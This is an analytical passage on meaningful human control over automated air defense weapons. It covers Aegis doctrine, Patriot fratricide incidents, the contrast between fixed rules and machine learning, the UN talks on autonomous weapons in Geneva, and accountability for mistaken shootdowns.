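Bode and Watts think human control has become "meaningless" in some situations. They base this on their catalogue of 28 air defense systems and on a closer study of mistaken shootdowns: Flight 655, the airliners lost over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, and the Patriot cases. They call control meaningless partly because the systems are too fast and too complex for operators to deliberate. They also mean that control has lost meaning over time, as militaries have handed one task after another to machines and left people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles." They argue that this practice has made a reduced human role seem normal before diplomats could agree on a standard.

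For human control over specific targeting decisions to be meaningful, Bode and Watts would require three things of operators besides the power to abort. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's output. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three. It had little training in recognizing false alarms, it had no data link, and the Army had taught it to trust the system. This explains why the crew's approval probably added so little.

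The catalogue is weaker support for their conclusion. It records what the machines can do but not how often crews use those functions, and an Aegis captain may sail for months with no doctrine active. The shootdowns all ended badly, so they leave out cases in which the crew caught a mistake, as Alpha Battery's did. Flight 655 is also a poor example, because the Vincennes crew would have done better to pay more attention to the computer.

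Applied strictly, the three conditions would also rule out Phalanx in automatic mode against a fast missile, since nobody can question the gun's choice in the few seconds between lock-on and firing. Few navies would give up a ship's last defense for that reason. Bode and Watts could answer that a simple, short-range weapon requires less of its operator. But then most of the control would come from limits that people set beforehand, which they consider less important than the operator's part in each decision.

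On the opposing view, the captain exercises judgment earlier, by approving a tested rule and choosing when to activate it, and the machine then carries out that decision. Scharre concluded from his visit to the Navy's training center that Aegis doctrine captures the captain's intent, and Captain Galluch described the months of review and testing behind it. One practical advantage is that a review board with weeks can consider far more than an operator with 15 seconds.

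However, the captain has judged only a type of target, without seeing the particular track. Under the definitions in the Pentagon's directive, a general class of targets is not a "specific target group," so a captain who activates a rule for low, fast, closing tracks has not selected the targets. The captain has still exercised judgment by predicting that everything the rule matches should be shot down. That prediction may be much less reliable for a rule left active for a month beside an airfield than for one active for ten minutes over an empty sea.

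The argument also requires that someone actually decide to activate the rule. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. A crew given a default may never consider whether the rule suits that day's air traffic. In that case, neither the operator nor the person who switched the system on has exercised the judgment that Scharre and Galluch describe.

### Fixed rules and machine learning

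Much of the debate about autonomous weapons now concerns software that learns from data, and conclusions about one kind of system may not apply to another. Wood and colleagues make the latter point about military AI in general and want people to name the system they mean. The definition of AI they adopt includes learning from data and improving the system's own behavior, and an Aegis doctrine statement does neither.

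ARI, an American technology policy group, made the same distinction in April 2026. It described Aegis and Patriot as fixed IF-THEN systems, in which a given input always produces the same output and engineers can trace the reason. A machine-learning model instead learns its decision rules from examples. It can produce wrong outputs with high confidence when inputs differ from those examples, and neither its designers nor its operators can reliably predict when this will happen.

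The distinction matters when correcting a fault. After the Tornado was lost, engineers could in principle find the criterion it had matched, change the number, and work out which flight paths would still match. With a trained model, they would have to retrain and retest it without being able to read the new rule.

But ARI makes the older systems sound more predictable than they are in use. A fixed rule gives predictable results only for known inputs, and radar interference, missing IFF replies and delayed messages all changed the inputs in the cases above. When nobody has recorded the inputs, as on the night White died, engineers cannot trace the reason for a result either. The people who wrote the rule had also not adequately provided for an input like the Tornado, which is the failure ARI associates with machine learning. Automation bias is a risk with both kinds of software, because an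 operator who sees only a missile symbol cannot tell how the computer arrived at it.

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, except in time-critical defensive systems. A five-second minimum would prevent some instant launches, but it would not ensure good judgment, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. The exception would also remove the protection in many of the cases examined here, because a system that misclassifies an aircraft as a missile is likely to classify the engagement as time-critical.

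A system can also combine the two kinds of software. If a learned classifier labels a track "missile" and a fixed rule fires on that label, people can read the rule but not the reasoning behind the label, which is the rule's most important input. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that governments should treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That approach would suit older systems too, because the decisive choice in the Tornado case was the classification, made before anyone considered whether to fire.

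### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. They still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed the same lack of agreement.

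They also differ on what humans must contribute. An article on The Cove reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, a term the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" in a military publication, and NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care." The American and NATO wording more easily allows humans to make their decision when a crew activates a rule. "Meaningful human control" could also allow this, but Bode and Watts want it to apply to each targeting decision.

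The convention's expert group had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument before the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. A major question for air defense is whether any such instrument will copy the American exemption for urgent defense. If it does, its drafters will also have to decide whether the exemption covers piloted aircraft, and whether a computer's classification of a target is enough for the exemption to apply.

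### Who answers for a mistaken shot

Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. It also requires the military services to design and test weapons to minimize failures. It does not specify how to divide blame when everyone has done roughly what the job required and the system still kills a friendly pilot.

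The Tornado case shows how responsibility can disappear in this way. The crew could cite its orders and training, the commanders who wrote the orders could cite the computer's classification, and the people who set the criteria could cite the Army's need to recognize missiles from anywhere in the world. U.S. Central Command found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline.

A fairer test is who had both the knowledge and the time to prevent the shot. By this test, responsibility for the Tornado falls on the people who knew from earlier tests that Patriot misclassified tracks and had years to correct the fault or warn the crews. When a Phalanx gun shot down the aircraft towing its target in 1996, responsibility falls on the officer who gave the order to fire too early. The test can be unfair to senior people, who make many decisions under uncertainty and whose mistakes look obvious only afterward.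 It can also excuse an operator too readily, since Alpha Battery's officers had the same kind of screen as other Patriot crews and used the time they had to check it.

Navies answer this more simply by holding the captain responsible for whatever the ship does. This works quite well for a doctrine statement, because the captain can read it, have the crew test it against real traffic and refuse to activate it. The same approach is much less suited to a Patriot lieutenant in 2003, who apparently could not rewrite the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile.
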